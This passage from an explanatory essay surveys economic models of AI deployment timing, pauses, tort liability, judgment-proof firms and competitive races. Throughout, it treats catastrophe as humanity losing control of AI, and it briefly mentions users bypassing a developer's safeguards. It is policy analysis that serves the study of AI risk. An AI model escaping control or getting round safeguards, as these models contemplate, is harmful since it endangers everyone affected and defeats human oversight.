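The faster-growing technology does slightly better at first, because it soon outperforms the old one, but then falls far behind. Damage grows along with the technology. When the planner discounts at 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year is as bad as 71 years of damage at its starting level. If the damage grows by 3.8% a year, the figure is 500 years.

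The 500 comes from dividing 1 by the small gap between 4% and 3.8%, so it is very sensitive to the discount rate. Raising only that rate, to 6%, brings full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 years for the slower one, which reverses the surprising result. Faster growth can call for slower adoption, but in this example it does so only because the planner is patient.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms show up only through use. The model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

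Let full adoption bring $1bn of benefits per period and, if AI turns out to be harmful, $4bn of damage. Without learning, a planner should adopt if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose the chance is 35%, but the planner can withdraw the technology after the first period and does not discount the second. Adopting it everywhere costs an expected $0.4bn in the first period, but reveals whether it is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is safe, in which case the planner gains another $1bn in the second period. The plan is worth an expected $0.25bn, so the planner should adopt at once. Learning raises the cutoff from 25% to 40%.

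If nobody can withdraw the technology, learning moves both optimists and pessimists toward partial adoption. If no learning were possible, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt everywhere, and one who puts it at 28% would adopt nowhere. With learning, the first should start at two-thirds of full scale and the second at a little over 40%.

The choice between the models therefore depends on whether testing could reveal a particular harm before anyone uses the system, and whether users could stop once it appeared. Gans expects laboratory testing to work better for physical products and drugs than for systems whose effects depend on how people respond. For example, a school can't learn from a laboratory test whether chatbots will demotivate its students over several years. For a reversible harm of this kind, Gans has the better argument.

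A third fact that matters is how soon the harm appears. If a disaster takes 20 years to arrive, society learns nothing about it from using the technology until it is too late for the early adopters. For human extinction, the signal would be the catastrophe itself. Gans mostly has in mind harms like those of the internet, and the case for learning through use shouldn't be extended to extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that future work could study a middle course, in which society tries the technology in a few sectors first.

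### Can going faster be safer?

The models above compare a risky technology with a safe alternative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead start from a world that is already dangerous. They define catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Like Gan, they separate *state risk*, the danger of living with existing technology, from *transition risk*, the danger of developing the next level. A world with nuclear weapons faces state risk every year, while an experiment that might create a deadly virus carries transition risk.

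If humanity must pass through five dangerous levels of technology before reaching safety, and spends ten years at each with a 0.2% yearly hazard of catastrophe, the hazard adds up to 10%. Moving twice as fast cuts it to 5%, because people spend half as long in danger. Staying at one of these levels forever makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point with a world sent back to 1924, which would be safer at first but would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

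Transition risk behaves differently. If each of the five steps carries a 1% risk, the total is 5% at any speed. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) let this hazard grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Speed makes no direct difference if ζ is 1. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried experiments leave less time to learn from earlier ones, doubling the speed doubles the transition risk. The total in the example is then

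10% ÷ speed + 5% × speed

The total risk is 22.5% at half the original speed, 15% at the original speed, 14.1% at 1.4 times that speed and 15% again at twice the speed. More generally, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is above zero as long as any state risk exists, according to a passage from a newer version of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). That rate may still be lower than today's.

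The argument grows stronger as societies get richer, because they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version tied risk to consumption when technology is the more plausible source. In the 2024 model, technology can raise the hazard directly, and good policy can still bring it down.

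Safety policy has to respond to technology, though. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Speeding up technology then makes catastrophe certain where a long future had been possible, because the dangers arrive before the safeguards. This seems closer to the situation of an AI company whose models improve faster than regulators or safety researchers can work. Their main result assumes that everything speeds up together, including protective technology, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone is safe. Even balanced acceleration can raise risk in the next few decades while lowering it overall, so someone with a short horizon may reasonably oppose it.

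### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom asks when people now alive would want superintelligence launched, if a failed launch kills everyone. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises expected lifespan if the risk of failure is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Jones's cutoffs are far lower, partly because Jones's planner gets much less extra life. Bostrom's figure also gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first, though he notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

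The best date depends on how quickly the risk falls. People who wait have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, and they lose the long life that a successful launch would have given them. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as

yearly fall in launch risk > 2.5% × chance that the launch succeeds

At a launch risk of 20%, the risk must be falling by about two percentage points a year. With no discounting, Bostrom's lifespans imply these delays:

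| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

A higher discount rate can favor either deploying or waiting, so a modeler has to check whether the gains or the losses come later. In the worked case the harm came late, so a higher rate favored deploying. In Bostrom's basic model the main benefit is centuries of extra life, while the danger of a failed launch is immediate, so a higher rate favors waiting. If life after the launch would also be much better from the first day, a higher rate can again favor launching early.

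Bostrom then assumes that the rate of safety progress varies. Researchers make moderate progress until they have a system capable of AGI, very rapid progress for weeks or months once they can study it, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of these scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should launch early if it passes repeatedly and keep working on it if it fails.

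Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. Bostrom leaves out future generations, and people who give them weight would generally accept a longer delay. The old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young lose less by waiting. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground or to less careful developers.

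### How the assumed pace of safety work sets the date

Gan often favors pausing at the start. Catastrophe (again, losing control of AI) can happen during development as well as at launch. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. A month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, so research done earlier makes more of the development safer. At the start, each month of pausing with the usual safety effort cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.12 and adds only 0.002 while the company waits. After month 15.9, another month of pausing does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains.

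Even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the start is still the best time for a 12-month pause. The best time moves to month 9 only if half the early knowledge also stops being useful as models advance. In that case, pausing at month 9 instead of immediately lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%.

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a *risk ceiling*, which limits the monthly hazard, and a *deadline*, which limits the delay to any stage of development to one year. The final model's hazard would start at 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months available. But if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both limits.

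In one plan that comes close to this limit, the company spends a year entirely on safety and then repeats the normal development path. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of it and the rest can go to safety research. The plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

Both thresholds depend on the 8.3% figure. The AI Futures Project judged that a safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, and Gan derived the figure by treating that regime as a one-year pause. The scenario can show what follows from that judgment, but it isn't evidence that a one-year pause would help so much, because it assumes this. Readers of any timing model should check where its rate of safety progress came from.

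They should also check whether the recommended pause just matches the period when the modeler assumed fast progress. Bostrom's short pause after AGI covers the months when he expects researchers to learn most. If the real system proves hard to study, or its developers spend those months preparing products, the reason for pausing disappears.

The most direct check is to change the rate and see whether the date moves. In the 20% example above, cutting yearly progress from 20% to 5% of the remaining risk turns a delay of more than three years into an immediate launch. The worked case is just as sensitive. With the disaster 20 years away and a 2% discount rate, waiting is worthwhile only if a year of safety work lowers the risk by at least 0.59 percentage points. Society should wait if the work would cut the risk from 1% to 0.25% but deploy now if it would cut it only to 0.45%, a difference that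 a year of testing could hardly detect.

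## Working out how much of the loss the firm bears

A social planner counts everyone's losses, but a firm counts only the losses it expects to bear. The disaster in the worked case costs society $500bn, while the firm has $50bn to lose. The firm may not even lose that much, because a court may not hold it liable and any payment may come years later. One formula combines these factors:

firm's expected loss = p × q × min(H, A) ÷ (1 + r)^t

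Here p is the probability of disaster, q the probability that someone traces the harm to the firm and a court holds it liable, H the harm, A what the firm has to lose, r its discount rate and t the number of years until it pays. min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) uses the same formula without discounting.

If the firm is certain to pay for a disaster immediately, a year of safety work cuts its expected loss by 0.75% of $50bn, or $0.375bn. Waiting that year costs it $1bn in profit, so it deploys now, although society should wait. If the firm has only a 50% chance of being held liable and would pay 20 years later, waiting saves it only $0.03bn at a 10% discount rate. The table compares this firm with one rich enough to pay for the whole disaster.

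| When and whether the firm pays | Saving from waiting, $50bn to lose | Saving from waiting, $500bn to lose |
|---|---|---|
| At once, for certain | $0.375bn | $3.75bn |
| At once, with a one-half chance | $0.19bn | $1.88bn |
| After 20 years, with a one-half chance | $0.03bn | $0.28bn |

If the richer firm also gives up $1bn by waiting, it waits in the first two rows but deploys in the last. Slow and uncertain liability can therefore fail to deter even a firm that could pay in full.

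The firm also accepts more risk than society when the alternative is never to deploy. If it earns $1bn a year for ten years, its cutoff risk is $10bn ÷ $50bn, or 20%, compared with 4% for society. If we include the delay and the one-half chance of liability, the firm would deploy even if disaster were certain, because ten years of profit are worth about $6.1bn today and the expected payment is worth $3.7bn.

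A is easy to get wrong. A firm with $50bn of cash, buildings and computers may be worth $200bn on the stock market because investors expect large profits. If a disaster would end the business, its owners stand to lose the $200bn. Waiting then saves them $1.5bn, and the firm should wait because $200bn is above the break-even point of $133bn. Trout (2025) criticizes the standard model for leaving out future profits and aims other than money in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. A also depends on the date, because it is what the firm has when the bill arrives. If the firm's value grows by 10% a year, that growth cancels the discounting, but if it pays out its profits as dividends, there may be little left to collect.

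The value of q depends on what victims can prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that victims may struggle to prove a developer negligent if its AI agent's actions were hard to foresee. The developer could also blame a user who bypassed its safeguards, but it would have to identify that user and might have to show that the safeguards were adequate.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish escaping liability from being unable to pay, which earlier writers often treated as the same problem. The two problems need different remedies. If a firm has a 50% chance of escaping liability, courts can restore its incentive by doubling the damages, provided it can pay them. In the worked case, doubling the damages from $500bn to $1tn would not make the firm pay more, because it has only $50bn.

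### The judgment-proof problem

A person or firm is *judgment-proof* if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability just like one that brings $30,000. An electric utility with $100m of assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even when the plant isn't worth the risk to society. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is built.

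Once losses from a disaster exceed a firm's assets, the firm has no financial reason to care how much larger they get. In the worked case, adding the three larger losses from the discussion of fat tails quadruples society's expected loss but raises the firm's only from $0.5bn to $0.56bn.

A firm's incentive to wait also depends on the type of liability. Under *strict liability* a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under *negligence* it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a court would regard the year of safety work as sufficient care. A firm that waits then faces no liability under negligence, but still faces the remaining 0.25% risk under strict liability. Waiting saves it 1% of A under negligence and 0.75% under strict liability, so it waits if it has more than $100bn to lose under negligence, or $133bn under strict liability. Shavell finds more generally that negligence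 can lead some parties to take proper care when strict liability would not, though the poorest take too little care under either.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking for precautions that cost money. In a related effect, precautions are cheaper for a firm that a disaster would bankrupt, because it would then lose the money to its victims anyway. Trout notes that this matters little for tail risks. With a 1% chance of disaster, a dollar of safety spending is effectively only about one cent cheaper.

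Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would go toward harm the buyer couldn't have paid for itself. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as Texas did for oil and gas producers, but firms may then take less care if insurers can't observe their precautions. Governments can also require firms to hold minimum assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can keep poorer firms out of activities they should be free to pursue.

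*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) gives the example of young AI companies that already sell automated legal help to thousands of people. One systematic error could harm many of a company's customers at once, and the company's assets might cover only a fraction of the damage.

How much of the loss the largest developers would bear depends on the size of the disaster. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, used finances from mid-2025 to ask whether a $20bn liability would bankrupt them. It almost certainly would not have bankrupted Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but it plausibly would have bankrupted smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money. Trout concludes that other distortions matter more than firms' inability to pay damages. But he chose $20bn because it is about the most that insurers will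 cover, and an AI disaster could cause larger losses. He puts the largest companies' net assets in the hundreds of billions, so a $500bn disaster could exceed them.

### Liability or regulation?

If damages deter too little, a government can instead require precautions before any harm occurs. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares liability and regulation on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well for risks like a felled tree landing on a neighbor's garage. The person cutting the tree knows it better than any regulator, can probably pay for the damage, and is easy to identify. Regulation has the advantage when a firm exposes thousands of people to a chemical that may cause cancer decades later.

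In Shavell's formal model, the regulator can't tell how much harm each party could do, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the least dangerous parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability lets each party act on what it knows about its own risk, but its incentive to take care is weaker because it might not be sued or might lack the assets to pay in full. In Shavell's example, potential harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability requires everyone to spend $86.12 on precautions.

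| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, combining liability and regulation works better than either alone. The threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous parties exceed the standard, so the regulator can relax the standard for everyone else. In the last row, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so it adds nothing to regulation.

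Even there, the most dangerous party expects to pay 30% of the harm it causes, while the firm in the worked case, with a one-half chance of liability, expects to pay 5%. Shavell's reasoning therefore favors regulation, as long as the regulator can set a sensible standard. AI developers know their own systems better than regulators do, which favors liability. But the number that matters most is the effect of a year's safety work, and developers have little private knowledge of it because they are close to guessing too.

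A firm that meets a regulatory safety standard doesn't pay for the risk that remains, so it may still deploy systems that aren't worth that risk. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a firm from liability altogether, because courts make mistakes and unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity. Their argument is less persuasive for a disaster in which the firm would pay at most a tenth of the harm.

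### When nobody is left to sue

Damages require a surviving claimant, a working court and a defendant with something to lose. Human extinction removes all three, so q is zero and the formula gives an expected payment of zero, however large the harm. In Shavell's model, damages induce no care if q or A is zero. A disaster that spared some people but destroyed the courts would also reduce the expected payment to zero. If the disaster destroyed the firm's customers, the firm would lose its business, but no court order could add to that loss.

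Raising the damages can't fix this, and no commercial insurer can cover extinction. Trout suggests that pressing firms to prevent smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. This is plausible if the same failure, such as losing control of an AI agent, could lead to either. Any financial incentive aimed at extinction itself has to take effect beforehand, such as a fee for running a dangerous system.

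The people who run the firm would also die, which gives them a reason for caution apart from damages. At Jones's figure of $10m per life, cutting someone's risk of death by 0.75 percentage points is worth $75,000 to them. An executive who expects to gain more than that from an early launch may still go ahead. Very rich executives would pay far more to reduce their risk of death, but they may also gain far more from launching early.

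### Conflicts inside the firm

A firm's lenders and shareholders stand to gain and lose different amounts. Suppose lenders supplied $30bn of the $50bn and shareholders own the other $20bn. If a disaster would wipe out both, waiting reduces the lenders' expected loss by $0.225bn and the shareholders' by $0.15bn. The extra $1bn of profit from deploying now goes to the shareholders, since lenders receive fixed interest. The lenders would rather the firm waited, and may attach conditions to their loans. But if their loans are secured on the firm's data centers, they usually collect before accident victims do, so they have little reason to object to deploying now.

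Shareholders also disagree about whether to wait. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of the firm and of every other listed company, and those other companies bear half of the remaining $450bn of harm. Waiting saves the fund about $103m in expected losses and costs it $50m in profit, so the fund prefers to wait. A founder with all their money in the firm would prefer to deploy.

Executive pay can reward success more than it punishes failure. A stock option, the right to buy shares at a fixed price, gains value as the share price rises but can't be worth less than zero. If an early launch adds $10m to an executive's options and a disaster would wipe out $40m, waiting saves the executive an expected $0.3m and costs $10m. The executive's possible loss is four times the gain, compared with 50 times for the firm.

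Short tenures make this worse. The executive from the discussion of discount rates, who has a one-in-six chance of leaving each year, has only a 2.6% chance of still holding the job in 20 years. Trout cites a large body of sociological research finding that managers often resist safety spending that conflicts with profits. He also quotes John Downer's argument that short tenures and quarterly earnings make it hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. This evidence supports the direction of the effect but not any particular estimate of its size.

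Damage to its reputation adds to what the firm loses from a disaster. Customers can leave as soon as the disaster happens, without waiting for a court, so the lost business shouldn't be multiplied by q or discounted for the length of a lawsuit. It still can't exceed the value of the firm. Trout expects market pressure to work better when a product harms its buyers than when it harms strangers.

Anthropic's 2026 filing for its stock market listing lists many ways a firm could bear a loss. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's warning that safety incidents could bring regulatory intervention and damage its reputation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Chakravorti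 (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. One would expect this of a document written for investors. The filing's length also doesn't show how much weight the company gives these risks, since companies also list risks to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

Personal liability can deter people whom the firm's losses don't. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison may work where the threat of losing assets doesn't. But a penalty that applies only after a disaster has to be very large. Waiting lowers the chance of disaster by 0.75 percentage points, so the penalty must be worth more than 133 times what the executive gains by not waiting, or about $1.3bn for a $10m gain. A penalty for skipping a required test can be far smaller, because it applies whether or not a disaster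 happens.

### When one rational actor is the wrong model

Treating the firm as one actor does little harm when the people who control it would all make the same choice. In the worked case, the firm's interests and the executive's stock options both favor deploying now. But if the firm has $200bn to lose, it should wait, while the executive would still deploy. Higher damages might then have little effect on the decision, but a different pay contract for the executive might change it.

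The single-actor model also fails if managers misjudge small probabilities. Trout reviews research finding that people often round very small probabilities down to zero and that managers show similar biases. Older firms in industries that have already had disasters tend to do better. If managers treat a 1% risk as zero, they will calculate an expected loss of zero, however much the law would make the firm pay.

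An early launch by the $200bn firm wouldn't prove that its executives had put themselves first. They might have believed that the risk was 0.1%, in which case even removing it would save the firm only $0.2bn. Internal documents can help settle the question by showing what managers believed, who objected and who made the decision. DuPont's records, for example, let economists calculate whether polluting with a toxic chemical had been profitable for shareholders.

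Trout guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash in case of a major accident. Researchers could also test this intuition by looking for real cases in which a firm's stake changed and its managers' pay did not, or the reverse. If launches slowed when a company began to hold back bonuses for ten years, with its assets and legal exposure unchanged, that would be good evidence that the managers' own stakes had been driving its launch decisions.

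## Adding rival firms

So far, the firm in the worked case could wait a year without losing customers to a rival. If it has a rival, it may also lose the lead by waiting. In the simplest models of such a race, each firm chooses its speed or its level of safety once and cannot react later to what the others do.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) presents the model that most later work starts from. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own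 safety level, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for *enmity*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to firms and gives the example of e = 0.4, which means that a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. It adds that a disaster smaller than extinction would also leave every firm with nothing if it led to a complete ban on the technology.

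The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ, and finishing first is worth s × e more than letting a rival do so. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

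or at complete safety if this is more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. The most capable team wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead. If it leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team could draw level by choosing 0.5. With enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from losing, so it would do that, and the leader would have to cut its own safety. Both teams keep cutting until the leader's safety is 0.3, where the second team could catch up only by choosing 0, which makes disaster certain. With enmity of 0.4, the leader can stop cutting at 0.75.

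The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous because a team cuts its precautions when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Without any such information, it takes the precautions that suit an average team.

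The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own. Throughout the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but this isn't much use as advice because firms can hardly avoid learning how good their own systems are.

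### A rival in the worked case

Suppose a second, equally strong firm is ready to deploy a similar system. The firm that ends up leading the market wins a prize of $10bn on top of the ordinary profits both earn. If they deploy at the same time, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one waits a year while the other deploys, the waiting firm's chance falls to 20%.

Waiting therefore lowers the firm's chance of getting the $10bn by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $3bn, on top of the $1bn in profit it already gave up. The gain from deploying now rises from $1bn to $4bn. The firm with $50bn to lose still saves only $0.375bn by waiting, so it has an even stronger reason to deploy now.

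Adding a rival matters more for firms that would otherwise have waited. It raises the amount a firm must stand to lose before it waits from $133bn to $533bn. With a rival, a firm liable for the whole $500bn disaster would save $3.75bn by waiting but lose $4bn, so full liability is no longer enough to make it wait.

Society should still wait. One of the two firms will win the prize either way, so the $3bn that one firm gains by hurrying comes from the other's expected profit. Adding it to society's $2bn gain is an easy mistake that would reverse the answer, because $5bn is more than the $3.75bn that waiting saves.

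The firms may also be worse off. Suppose each has $200bn to lose and a disaster from either system would ruin both. Deploying a year early then adds 0.75% of $200bn, or $1.5bn, to *each* firm's expected loss. The table shows what a firm gains or loses compared with both waiting.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | $0 | −$4.5bn |
| Firm deploys now | +$2.5bn | −$2bn |

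Each firm is $2.5bn better off deploying now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore deploy, and each ends up $2bn worse off than if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, similar to the situation of the hockey players who went without helmets. A rule that made both firms wait would benefit both.

Rivalry gives a firm a reason to accept a common rule only if the firm bears enough of the loss. If both firms wait, each gives up $1bn and saves 1.5% of what it has to lose, so each benefits only if it has more than about $67bn to lose. Two firms with $50bn each to lose would prefer no rule.

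### Racing toward something not worth winning

In the table above, each firm would rather win the race than have nobody race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms can race even without this preference. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI.

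If more firms share the industry's fixed resources, they spend a larger part of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. At some number of firms, which the paper calls a critical market size, reaching AGI stops having a positive expected value for the firm that reaches it, but firms still race in markets above that size.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AGI brings the winner $100bn, a catastrophe costs every firm $200bn, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 60% of $100bn minus 40% of $200bn, or −$20bn on average, so a firm on its own would stay out. But if a rival is going to reach AGI anyway, a firm that stays out still faces a 40% chance of losing $200bn, with no chance of the prize. Its average loss is $80bn, which is worse than the $20bn it would lose on average by winning. Dziuda told UChicago Harris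 (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

*The Suicide Region* (Tan 2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. In that model, rivals deploy early even though the expected value is negative, because a catastrophe would harm all of them no matter which one caused it.

The argument assumes that the rival will reach AGI whether or not the firm takes part. If the firm's withdrawal would give everyone else several more years for safety work, the payoff from staying out looks higher than −$80bn. Withdrawal is more likely to help when there are two firms than when there are ten. The argument also assumes that the firm's own AGI would be as dangerous as its rival's. Every firm in a race can believe that it is more careful than the others, which would give it another reason to race.

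Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each then has enough for both speed and precautions. Restricting computing power could therefore improve safety in one market and reduce it in another.

### When a racing lab will accept another month

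These models show the direction of rivalry's effect but not its size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect on the 18-month scenario of AI development from his work on risk ceilings. Catastrophe again means losing control of AI, which destroys the future profits of every lab (AI company). Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power goes to making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

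A lab's payoff is

chance of no catastrophe × discount for the arrival date × (B + Π × chance of winning the prize)

where B is what every lab earns if nothing goes wrong and Π is the prize for leading the market.

The central quantity is the *value of a month*, V, Gan's term for the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids if every lab takes one month longer. A value of 1% means the month lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. As with the pauses in his earlier paper, the benefit of extra safety research counts toward V, and the longer exposure to existing systems counts against it.

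Suppose first that a common rule sets one speed for all labs, and that it aims at their joint profits. Another month of delay costs them r, the monthly discount rate. It doesn't change who wins the prize, because they all slow down together. The rule should therefore accept another month as long as

V ≥ r

A lab that chooses alone compares different amounts.

1. Its own delay lowers the industry's hazard by only V/N, because it is one of N labs and each contributes an equal part of the danger.
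2. It loses r to discounting, like everyone else.
3. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the contest rewards speed. If the labs are level, each has a 1/N chance, and a month's delay lowers it by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N).

To compare that last loss with the others, multiply it by Π and divide by B + Π/N, which is what the lab expects to earn. The result is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn, Π/(Π + NB). The lab accepts another month if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

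V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and a prize that makes up half of the industry's earnings. The right-hand side then has three parts:

- 0.25% a month is ordinary discounting, which the common rule also counts.
- 0.50% arises because each lab ignores two-thirds of the hazard it creates. This is the risk externality again, although here it falls only on the other labs.
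- 7.5% comes from the contest for the prize.

They sum to about 8.3%, so a racing lab demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as a common rule would.

With κ at 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 2.5. If one of two evenly matched labs waited a year, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 29%, a loss of 21 percentage points. The worked case assumes a loss of 30 points, so speed matters somewhat more there.

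### How much of the race comes from the prize

Labs slow down until V falls to the level they demand. The table shows the result for racing labs, for a common rule, and for two hypothetical cases in which Gan removes one of the two forces that make the first two results differ.

| Case | V at which labs stop slowing | Computing power for capability research | Months to the end | Probability of catastrophe |
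|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| No risk externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes large enough to keep the research from taking hundreds of times longer. It is hard to imagine companies agreeing to this rule. If the rule is allowed to add at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

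The prize's share of the 69-point gap between racing and the common rule depends on whether the analyst first removes the contest for the prize or the risk externality. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first lowers it from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers it from 33% to 6%, which accounts for 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

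The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so there is no unique way to divide the result between them. A lab that counted the whole hazard of its own research would demand 2.75% a month, with 0.25% for discounting and 2.5% for the prize. Counting only a third of the hazard triples that to 8.25%. Quoting the 91% without the 39% makes the prize seem more important than it is in the model.

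The attribution also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%. By that average, labs' disregard for others' losses accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

None of these numbers comes from data on real labs. The 75% and the 18 months are again from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumes the racing speed, supposing that labs put half of their computing power into research. He calculates that V is 8.3% at that speed, then chooses κ so that labs would settle at exactly that speed. The 7.5% is therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and the risk externality. If real labs race for some other reason, such as a belief that the danger is small, Gan's method would still attribute their speed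 to the prize.

The fit determines only the product of κ and π, so a small prize that depends heavily on speed would fit as well as a large prize that depends on it weakly. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need evidence on how much market share companies lose by launching late. The 30 points in the worked case represent this loss.

The common rule maximizes the labs' joint profits. It leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so it doesn't set the best speed for society either.

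### Where the fit breaks down

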